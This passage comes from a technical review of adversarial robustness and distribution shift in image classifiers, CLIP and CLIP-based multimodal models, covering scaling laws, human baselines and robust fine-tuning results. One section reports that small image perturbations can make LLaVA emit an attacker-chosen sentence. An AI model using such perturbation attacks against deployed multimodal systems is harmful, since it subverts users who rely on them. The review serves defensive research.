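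In Wu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4% as robust accuracy also rose. According to Chen and colleagues' theorems, more data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 the gap has narrowed, though it hasn't closed. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the ten most robust models trailed the best ordinary one by about 21 points.

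### More computation with and without more data

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 models with different sizes, losses, attack strengths and training lengths, some of them with a million generated images. The best robust accuracy for a given amount of computation grew only as the 0.01th power of that amount. Ten times the computation would therefore multiply accuracy by about 1.023, taking a model from 60% to about 61.4%. Models trained with the generated images improved faster as computation grew. The use of those images, the choice of loss and the size of the network were the best predictors of a model's robustness.

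Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce one of Gowal and colleagues' results using the published settings and code as a guide, and got 59.92% instead of 63.58%. By their own formula, closing that gap with computation alone would take several hundred times as much. Small details of a training recipe can evidently matter more than a lot of extra computation, so the slow growth they measured may partly reflect their recipe. They also compared only two amounts of data, too few to show how robustness grows with the number of images.

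### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues measured that growth directly by training eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters (adjustable weights), on 5 million to 100 million generated images. Each network saw nearly every image just once. They also used seven generator settings to vary image quality, which they measured with FID, a score for how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones. A perfect set would score 0, and theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

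For a network with N parameters and D perfect training images, their law gives the loss on attacked test images as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

The A term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the B term is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. The fitted values are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. For imperfect images, the formula multiplies E by (1 + FID)^0.16 and B by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Poorer images therefore raise the loss that no amount of data can remove, and adding more of them reduces the loss by less.

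The exponents are small, so progress is slow. Halving the B term takes about 20 times as many images. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss to robust accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, for a PGD attack that gives results about a point higher than AutoAttack. Putting a network of 100 million parameters and their best generated images into these formulas gives the following:

| Training images | Predicted robust accuracy |
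|---|---|
| 5 million | 61.4% |
| 100 million | 69.5% |
| 1 billion | 72.9% |
| 10 billion | 74.8% |
| unlimited | 77.7% |
| unlimited, with an unlimited network | 83.7% |
| unlimited and perfect, with an unlimited network | 89.8% |

Within the range of the experiments, the law predicted losses well. It predicted the losses for two generator settings left out of the fit, although this version fitted the very worst images poorly. It also implied that the previous record-holding network was too large for the number of images it had trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore trained a network less than a third of its size on more images, using the same amount of computation, and it scored 71.59%, compared with the old record of 70.69%.

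Their record network had about 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples. They drew these from 300 million distinct generated images, repeating some, and mixed in one CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, within about one percentage point of what the formulas give.

The long-range forecasts deserve less trust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, about 90%, would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with perfect images, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their record run took roughly 1.4 × 10^21. But 90% is almost exactly the ceiling their formulas predict, and each further gain near that ceiling takes vastly more computation. The same formulas predict that 85% would take only about 3 × 10^24 operations with perfect images, but would be impossible at any scale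 with their best actual images.

The ceiling depends on the form of the scaling law. Another formula fitted to the same experiments gives E as 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach the human level. It is sound to conclude that scaling this recipe won't reach that level, but the exact number of operations means little. A better recipe would follow a different law.

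### Images that no longer match their labels

The predicted ceiling might come from the attacked images rather than the networks, because a change of 8/255 may be enough to make the original label wrong on an image only 32 pixels wide. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that their record network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, sorted the attacked versions into CIFAR-10's ten classes and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then labelled the unaltered originals.

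On average, the people labelled about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. If they would also have labelled all of the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%.

GPT-4 got 44.12% of the 2,629 right, which comes to 85.31% by the same calculation.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The remaining 727 were invalid, and some of these no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most observers chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed. Gaziv and colleagues had reported in 2023 that changes computed against robust networks can also mislead people on larger images.

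Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273), and people's estimated score rises to 96.46%. The gap widens slightly, from 16.8 to 17.0 points. Invalid images are a good reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they don't explain why the network does worse than people.

The human figure of 90.46% is probably too high as an estimate of human robust accuracy. AutoAttack searched for changes that would mislead the network, and a search aimed at people might find changes that mislead them more often within the same budget. The calculation also counts people as correct on 7,371 images that they never saw. A lesser concern is that all three observers belonged to the research team.

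The attack caused only part of the human error. People scored about 25 points higher on the original images but still got roughly 300 of them wrong, which accounts for about a third of their errors. The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is therefore less impressive than it looks, since it arose partly because people had trouble with tiny, blurry photographs.

### The leaders in 2025 and 2026

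Bartoldson and colleagues' network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gave it the same rank in June. Wu and colleagues have published a higher score that the leaderboard doesn't include. Their larger vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. (No adapted attack has tested that score, as far as the leaderboard shows.)

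They used 50 million generated images, a sixth as many as Bartoldson and colleagues, but repeated them so that the network trained on about as many samples in total. Five times as much training on the same images raised the network's robust accuracy from 72.17% to 74.97%. With a different design and more repetition, this network did slightly better than Bartoldson and colleagues' despite seeing fewer distinct images, but the two networks differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered.

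Robust accuracy is much lower on CIFAR-100. The leader on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list scores 42.67% with 50 million generated images, and Wu and colleagues report 44.07%. On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy has risen from 47% to 75% in eight years, while ordinary classifiers were already above 99% on unattacked images in 2019.

### A billion images from the web

Generated images make CIFAR-10 larger but not much more diverse, because they imitate the same source. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained on up to about 1.3 billion captioned web images. To reduce computation, they used shrunken images and a one-step attack for a long first stage, then full-sized images and a three-step attack for a much shorter final stage. For images with captions instead of class labels, the attack was designed to break the match between image and caption,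 as measured with a CLIP-style text encoder that stayed fixed throughout training.

Their largest network, with a billion parameters, reached 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, compared with a previous best of 59.6%. It reached 83.9% on unaltered images. RobustBench's own ImageNet models reach at most about 64% under attack, according to Bunzel's July 2026 tally. These figures aren't comparable with those for CIFAR-10, where the attacker's budget is twice as large.

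Four of their runs used the same mid-sized network and differed in data and length of training. They tested these with a 20-step PGD attack:

| Training data | Images shown, with repeats | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 0.3 billion | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.3 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 0.8 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
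| ImageNet plus 400 million web images | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |

Only the first two rows differ in data alone. Using ten times as many images added a modest 1.4 points, and training longer on the larger set added another 2.2. Wang and colleagues report that longer training on ImageNet alone brought diminishing returns, so a larger dataset seems to help partly by making further training worthwhile.

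Increasing network size also helped more when there was more training data. Roughly doubling it improved robust accuracy by 0.2 points with ImageNet and 2.2 points with ImageNet-21K. Bartoldson and colleagues' law doesn't include this interaction because it adds separate terms for the network and the data. However, they fitted it to runs that used each image about once, while the ImageNet runs used each photograph about 200 times.

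Wang and colleagues credit the "richness and diversity" of the larger datasets, but their experiments can't separate the effect of diversity from that of size. ImageNet-21K has ten times as many images and nineteen times as many classes as ImageNet, and the web images differ from both datasets in style and source.

### Robustness to other attacks

All these networks were trained against one kind of attacker, who may change every pixel value by a small amount. A different attacker might change a few values by a lot. Researchers define each kind of attacker by how they measure and limit the changes. An l∞ budget limits the largest single change, an l2 budget limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, and an l1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes.

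An ImageNet picture contains 150,528 numbers. The usual l2 budget of 2 lets an attack move four of them across the full brightness range, and the usual l1 budget of 75 lets it move 75 of them, or 25 whole pixels. Training at an l∞ budget of 4/255 never exposes a network to changes like these, because each number can move by at most 4/255 of the range.

Some robustness still carries over to attacks that a network was not trained against. Wang and colleagues' largest network, trained only against l∞ attacks, scored 70.4% at the l2 budget and 46.7% at the l1 budget, while the best earlier networks trained the same way scored 56.2% and 33.8%. Encouragingly, the improvement on these unfamiliar attacks was at least as large as on the familiar one. But the l1 attack still lowered the network's accuracy by 37 points, compared with 13 for the l∞ attack.

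Network design matters as well as data. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small design changes, chiefly in how a network's first layers process the image, improved robustness to unseen l1 and l2 attacks even more than to the l∞ attacks used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under l1, l2 and l∞ budgets of several sizes. It makes a case for reporting such results routinely, because a score for a single budget can hide failures under others.

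The size of the attack budget matters as well as its kind. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested whether models that take both images and text resist attacks better when they use more computation on each answer. A model whose image encoder had received only light adversarial training gained little from the extra computation until the researchers reduced the attack budget to 16/255. They argue that heavily altered images are too unlike the training data for extra computation to help.

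## Web-trained models under attack

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* improved robustness with a billion web images because it adversarially perturbed the images before training on them. Developers train most web-scale models, including the original CLIP, without adversarial examples. If enough varied data alone produced worst-case robustness, these models should have some of it.

### Standard CLIP at small budgets

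CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. To classify a photograph, researchers write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a magpie", and choose the caption whose embedding is closest in direction to the picture's. They call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the test dataset. An attacker looks for small pixel changes that move the picture's embedding away from the right caption and towards a wrong one.

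The smallest attack budget in common use is 1/255. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attack raise or lower each value by at most 1. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) reports that a small CLIP model's accuracy averaged 64.42% on unaltered images and 4.90% under a 100-step PGD attack at this budget. The averages cover 15 datasets, including images of everyday objects, pets, satellite views and tissue samples.

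The 4.90% accuracy under PGD overstates the model's robustness. AutoAttack, with the same 1/255 budget and the same datasets, reduced accuracy to 0.09%. The PGD attack moved every pixel value by the full budget at each step, which is probably too coarse to search the allowed range well. Even with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, it left accuracy at about 3%, higher than AutoAttack did at 1/255.

Larger CLIP models do no better. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several sizes on 16 datasets, and *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tested three of the biggest on ImageNet. The table lists the models roughly from smallest to largest.

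| Standard CLIP model | Test images | Budget and attack | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 15 datasets | 1/255, AutoAttack | 64.8% | 0.09% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 datasets | 1/255, PGD with 10 steps | 63.6% | about 1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 datasets | 4/255, AutoAttack | 63.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255, two of AutoAttack's attacks | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | ImageNet | 2/255, two of AutoAttack's attacks | 77.2% | 0.0% |
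| ViT-g/14 | ImageNet | 2/255, two of AutoAttack's attacks | 77.8% | 0.0% |

CLIP trained on over 300 times as many images as a standard ImageNet classifier but did no better under attack at 8/255. The scores are so close to zero that a small benefit from the extra data wouldn't be visible. The data might slightly increase the change needed to cause an error, but for the smallest CLIP model, a change of one brightness step or less is nearly always enough.

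Naghavian and Tavassolipour's tables compare two versions of the same CLIP model, one trained further on ordinary images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the other on attacked versions of those images. This separates the effect of extra images from the effect of attacking them. Training on ordinary images raised accuracy on unaltered TinyImageNet pictures from 57% to 79%, but it raised average robust accuracy over the 15 datasets under AutoAttack only from 0.09% to 0.26%. Training on attacked images raised that average to 29.08%.

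Nie and colleagues studied which parts of an image the attacks exploit. Random noise of up to 4/255 barely moved CLIP's embeddings, but optimised changes of 1/255 moved them a long way, mostly through fine detail. An attack restricted to coarse patterns had to change pixels by up to about 16/255 to do the damage that fine patterns did at 2/255. They conclude that CLIP relies on fine patterns much more than people do. That would fit the Gaussian example, in which the ordinarily trained model relied on many weak pixels.

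### Altered images that nobody optimised

Optimised attacks leave ordinary models too close to zero to rank them. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, got a wider spread of scores by using alterations that they fixed in advance. They tested 36 released models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, on six families of images:

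- photographs with random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- photographs under a semi-transparent pattern of circles, modelled on the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots
- photographs under similar patterns of nested polygons
- objects cut out of photographs and pasted onto black or noisy backgrounds
- the corrupted photographs of ImageNet-C
- ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet classes

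For each family they calculated a failure rate, which is the share of images that a model classified correctly before the alteration and wrongly after it. (They had to estimate this from the fall in accuracy for the last two families.) They then averaged the six rates and fitted a line:

failure rate in % = 55.53 − 3.16 log₁₀(number of training images).

The line gives a failure rate of 36.3% for 1.2 million images and 22.9% for 22 billion, so an 18,000-fold increase in data lowers the failure rate by about 13.5 points. If the trend continued, reaching 5% would take about 10^16 images, about 450,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the study.

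Some of those 13.5 points may be due to model size rather than data. Developers tend to train larger models on larger datasets, and the correlation between the two sizes was 0.59 here. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in model size cut the failure rate by 12.53 points, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 0.46. On that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest would cut the failure rate by about two points.

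The second estimate is probably too low. Two comparisons in the same study hold the network design fixed. The BEiTv2 model failed on 25.4% of images when trained on 1.2 million photographs and on 20.1% when trained on 14 million. A CLIP model's failure rate fell from 27.1% to 24.3% when its web dataset grew from 400 million to 2.5 billion images. The joint fit predicts a drop of half a point or less in each case.

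One likely reason for the mismatch is that the largest datasets are also the least carefully selected. Zimmerli and colleagues fitted separate trends for models trained on web-crawled data and models trained on other data, and each group improved by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data. But at any given dataset size, the web-trained models had a failure rate about 7 points higher, and they would have needed roughly 30 times as many images to catch up. Pooling the groups therefore hides part of the benefit of more data within each group.

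The largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels or captions, had the lowest failure rate, at 10.3%. It was trained on 142 million curated images. SigLIP2, a model of almost the same size, had a failure rate nearly as low but used 155 times as many images. Curation is a plausible reason DINOv2 did at least as well with fewer images, though the two models also differ in training method. Curated data wasn't enough by itself. On the circle patterns, the smallest DINOv2 failed on 60.2% of images and the largest on 13.4%, although both used the same 142 million training images.

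None of these slopes measures worst-case robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues call their alterations black-box attacks, but they applied the same ones to every model and did not search for alterations that would make a particular model fail. The choice of alteration matters a lot even among their eleven overlay patterns. The CLIP model trained on 2.5 billion images failed on 24.3% of images on average, but on 77.3% under the most damaging pattern. An optimiser searches far more possible alterations separately for each image, which is how it makes standard CLIP models fail on essentially every image. Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

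### Six people and five models

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on one of the hardest polygon patterns. Each person sorted 25 pictures at each of four opacities into ten easily distinguished classes, with no time limit. Five models sorted the full set of pictures into the same ten classes.

| Opacity (out of 255) | People | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 trained on overlays | ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv2-B |
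|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 97.3% | 89.3% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| 96 | 96.0% | 52.1% | 97.4% | 90.0% | 87.4% | 95.8% |
| 128 | 93.3% | 26.2% | 87.2% | 59.5% | 69.1% | 86.5% |

People stayed above 93% accuracy at every opacity level, so the patterns don't hide the objects. People were clearly ahead of every model only at the highest opacity. Three models beat them at opacity 64 and one did at 96, so the results don't support Zimmerli and colleagues' conclusion that people consistently outperformed every model. With 150 human answers at each level, one answer changes the human score by two-thirds of a percentage point, so the small differences mean little in either direction.

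The two ResNet-50 columns show the effect of training on a similar pattern. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, this older network scored 26.2% under the heaviest pattern. After three more passes through the same photographs, with a simpler and fainter polygon pattern over half of them, it scored 87.2%. The CLIP model, trained on 2 billion web images without such patterns, scored 69.1%. Training on one kind of pattern thus helped more than a thousandfold increase in general data did. The benefit was narrow, however, because the retrained network handled new shapes and rotations but did noticeably worse when the pattern's colours changed.

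### Adding attacks to CLIP's training

Adversarial training from scratch is expensive at web scale, so the first attempts to make CLIP robust started from the finished model. Mao and colleagues introduced a method called TeCoA in 2023. It attacks labelled ImageNet photographs and adjusts the image encoder until each attacked photograph matches its own class caption again. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that the result generalises poorly to other datasets. In 2024 Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE, which needs no labels. For each photograph x, it minimises

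max over δ of ‖g₀(x) − g(x + δ)‖²,

where g₀ is the original image encoder, g is the new one, and δ is a change within the budget. The attacked photograph's embedding then stays close to the one that the original encoder gave the clean photograph. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into systems built around the old one.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, attacked the images from the start of training instead. Their model, ΔCLIP, trained on about 5.8 billion attacked samples from DataComp-1B, a web dataset of 1.4 billion images. They compared ΔCLIP with the other methods at an attack budget of 4/255, using two strong attacks of the kind in AutoAttack on 1,000 images from each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on attacked ones.

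| Model | Images attacked in training | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | none | 76.6% / 0% | 77.5% / 0% | 79.4% / 0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 74.9% / 42.5% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 37.8% / 8.5% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 70.8% / 35.4% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 63.8% / 12.7% |
| ΔCLIP | DataComp-1B | 74.8% / 60.0% | 46.1% / 21.6% | 91.7% / 88.0% |

TeCoA lost relatively little of CLIP's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, but on the other two datasets it lost at least half and gained little robustness. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits because its images lack diversity. This is consistent with ΔCLIP's lead under attack, which grows from 18 points on ImageNet to 75 on car models. However, ΔCLIP is also a larger network, trained partly on machine-written captions and with an extra captioning task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of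 the data. Even with a billion training images, ΔCLIP scored 37.8% on satellite photographs, well below standard CLIP's 61.4%, and only 5.0% under attack.

Wang and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary accuracy as little to none, but they compare ΔCLIP with a smaller model trained on different data. Zimmerli and colleagues tested an ordinary CLIP model that, like ΔCLIP, was trained on DataComp-1B. It scored 76.9% on ImageNet, about two points more than ΔCLIP, despite having a smaller network. An ordinary model of ΔCLIP's size would probably score even higher.

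More detailed captions can reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy without adding images. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, fine-tuned CLIP on attacked ImageNet photographs, pairing each with a detailed machine-written caption instead of just a class name. Over 16 other datasets, ordinary accuracy averaged 51.6%, compared with 43.3% for TeCoA, and robustness to AutoAttack at 4/255 was also the best on average. Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, review eight earlier defences and treat the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets as the central problem for all such methods.

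Making one of CLIP's encoders robust does not make the other robust. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder on 80,000 captions to resist single-character changes. This raised the ViT-L/14 model's accuracy at classifying attacked news articles by topic from 44.7% to 60.1%, but its accuracy on attacked images stayed at 0.0%. Replacing only the image encoder with a FARE version raised accuracy on attacked images to 47.6% for perturbations of up to 2/255, but left accuracy on attacked text unchanged. With both encoders replaced, the model resisted both kinds of attack, but its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images fell from 76.4% to 72.6%.

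### Language models that take images

Many models that answer questions about pictures, including the widely studied open model LLaVA, use a CLIP image encoder to pass visual information to a language model, and they inherit the encoder's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA with standard CLIP answered 71.5% of questions correctly on a common benchmark, but only 0.3% when an attacker could change the pictures by 4/255. With ΔCLIP as its encoder, LLaVA scored 74.8% without an attack and 59.6% under attack. With the same limit on changes to the pictures, an attacker could also make the standard version produce a chosen sentence in every trial, but never succeeded against the versions with robust encoders.

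Attacking the images during LLaVA's instruction tuning improved robustness further, mostly at larger attack budgets. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 41.1% to 52.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about five points. The same procedure failed completely with a standard CLIP encoder.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found the same problem in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where training LLaVA against attacks with a standard CLIP encoder made it worse on both attacked and unaltered pictures. With the encoders from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, LLaVA scored an average of 11.7 points higher on question answering under strong attacks than with FARE-style replacements. Training LLaVA itself against attacks then added another 4.3 points. Apparently the image encoder has to be robust before the rest of the system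 can benefit from this training.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training with captions is what matters, and that scale without captions is not enough. Their evidence for the second claim is weak because the encoders that transferred well had both web-scale data and captions, while the ones that transferred badly had only ImageNet and its labels. An encoder adversarially trained on web-scale data without captions would have separated the effect of scale from the effect of captions.

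They also tested a defence that needs much less computation, applying strong random transformations to each picture before giving it to an ordinary LLaVA. This raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker knew the model's weights but not that the pictures would be transformed, so the defence may not work against an attack designed to account for the transformations. Nie and colleagues' defence, which filters and corrects suspicious pictures, raises a similar doubt. On one set of scenes, it scored higher on attacked pictures (66.3%) than on clean ones (63.0%), which is odd if the attack was meant to defeat the defence.

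LLaVA is small and old by the standards of late 2026, and these strong attacks require a model's weights, which the developers of the leading commercial systems don't release. Results are also hard to compare across open models. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey from March 2026, describes the field's evaluation methods as fragmented.

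## Web-trained models under natural distribution shift

An attack that changes each pixel value by a single brightness step makes standard CLIP models misclassify almost every image. The same models do much better than earlier ImageNet classifiers on new photographs and drawings. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is robustness, because a model that does well on ImageNet usually does well on other pictures too.

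### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from five test sets that reuse ImageNet's classes. The sizes below come from *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026).

| Test set | Images | ImageNet classes covered | What differs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, collected in nearly the same way |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 113 | unusual poses, camera angles and backgrounds |
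| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white drawings |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified |

ObjectNet has 313 classes, but ImageNet classifiers can be tested only on the 113 that overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-R has 200 classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Choosing among fewer classes is easier, so a model can score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet without being especially robust. A fair comparison restricts ImageNet to the same 200 classes.

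### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

NoisyStudent, a network that Google trained using 300 million extra images, scores 80.2% on ImageNetV2. The best of the original CLIP models scores 70.1% without any training on ImageNet's labelled examples. NoisyStudent's higher score doesn't show that it is more robust, because it also does better on ImageNet itself, by 88.3% to 76.2%. Comparing the two models' drops in accuracy doesn't settle which is more robust either, because ordinary models' accuracy drops less as they become more accurate.

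Taori and colleagues instead asked what an ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score. They took 78 networks trained only on ImageNet, without any special robustness method, and fitted a baseline β that predicts shifted accuracy from ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ImageNet accuracy of f).

The baseline is a straight line when both accuracies are on the logit scale, where logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

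logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b.

ResNet-101, a standard ImageNet network, and CLIP both have 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. ResNet-101 loses about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so the baseline β(76.2%) is about 64%. CLIP scores 70.1% on ImageNetV2, a loss of only about 6 points, so its effective robustness is 70.1 − 64, or about 6 points. For NoisyStudent, the baseline predicts a loss of 8.6 points, and the model lost 7.5 in Taori and colleagues' tests, so its effective robustness is only 1.1 points. Its higher ImageNet accuracy predicts most of its advantage over ResNet-101.

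A line through these two baseline points has w ≈ 0.91 and b ≈ −0.48. Moving to ImageNetV2 nearly halves an ordinary classifier's odds of being right. ResNet-101's odds fall from 3.2:1 to about 1.8:1, while CLIP's fall only to 2.3:1.

A high ρ isn't always useful, because a method can raise it by making a model worse on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore also checked whether each method raises accuracy on the shifted data. In one test, they counted a network as correct only if it labeled every frame in a short video clip correctly. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test, but their accuracy was 8.5 points lower than that of the ordinary networks they were based on. Robustness to attacks was also almost uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (a correlation of −0.05).

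### How regular the baseline is

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the baseline explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2. They found equally tight lines for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer version of it, including old methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. Changing a model's size or training time moved it along the line but not off it, as did removing training images at random. Testing on satellite images from later years gave a similar line.

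Miller and colleagues explain this regularity with a version of the Gaussian model. Write μ for the class pattern, σ for the noise and θ for a linear classifier's weights, scaled to length 1. The classifier is right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the noise by γ, multiply the pattern by α and move it a distance s in a random direction Δ. The accuracy becomes

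Φ((α θ·μ + s θ·Δ)/(γσ)).

In d dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d in size, or 1/400 for images with 160,000 values. Without that small term, Φ⁻¹ of the shifted accuracy is α/γ times Φ⁻¹ of the original accuracy for every classifier. This gives a straight line, because Φ⁻¹ stretches accuracies much as the logit does.

The argument fails if the direction of the shift depends on the classifier. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to point directly against it, which makes the neglected term 400 times its typical size. A model can also do better than the pattern implies if its training data contains information about Δ. For example, a model that has learned from drawings may well do better on ImageNet-Sketch than its ImageNet score predicts.

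The linear trend between accuracy on the original data and accuracy after a shift has exceptions. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital. Networks with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images, as their theory suggests. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with better original accuracy do worse after the shift.

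The line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-A accuracy has a bend in it because of how ImageNet-A's creators selected the photographs. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so rapid progress on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of robustness.

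### CLIP above the line

CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 6 points, much higher than that of earlier models trained on extra data. Taori and colleagues had measured 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images, and −0.2 for a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from Google.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, who introduced CLIP, tested it on the five sets above and two sets of video frames. On average, ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy. (On ImageNetV2 alone, the best one closed about half.)

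CLIP's raw scores were also strong. It scored 12 points below NoisyStudent on ImageNet but beat it by 14 points on ImageNet-R, 13 on the sketches and 4 on ObjectNet.

Some of the advantage comes from CLIP's use of words to define classes. One of the video sets has a class called "person", which CLIP can use directly, but an ImageNet classifier has to rely on narrower classes such as baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers. Radford and colleagues found that using each test set's own class names added 5 points to CLIP's average effective robustness, mostly on a few sets. Copies of test images in the training data seem to matter less. A search for near-duplicates across 35 test datasets found a median overlap of 2.2%, and removing them rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. The effect of training images that resemble test images without being copies is harder to assess, but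 experiments on the training data can address it.

### People on ImageNetV2

If ImageNetV2's photographs were simply harder than ImageNet's, people should lose accuracy on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, with five of themselves as labellers. They practised on 3,000 ImageNet pictures and compiled a 400-page guide to the classes, which include 118 breeds of dog. Each person then labelled 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. An answer counted as correct if it matched any valid label for the image, since about a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one.

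The human participants' scores changed by between −0.9 and +0.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, which is within sampling error. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. The accuracy of a network trained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%, although it had done about as well as a typical person on ImageNet. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both sets, while the best network dropped from 95% to 89%.

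Three of the five people had seen the test images at least six months earlier, when they decided which labels were valid. The other two had not, and they lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points, so memory probably doesn't explain the result. All five also reviewed the labels after the test, which may have raised their scores, but there is no obvious reason it would have raised them more on one set than the other. The experiment shows what careful, trained people can do, and is weaker evidence of how accurately an average person would tell terriers apart.

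CLIP appeared a year later, and its loss of 6 points isn't directly comparable with these figures because it was scored with only one correct label per image. A network of the same design, also trained on the Instagram images, loses 8.4 points under that stricter scoring and 5.9 when every valid label counts. CLIP's loss would probably also shrink if every valid label counted, but it is unlikely to disappear.

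### What fine-tuning on ImageNet does

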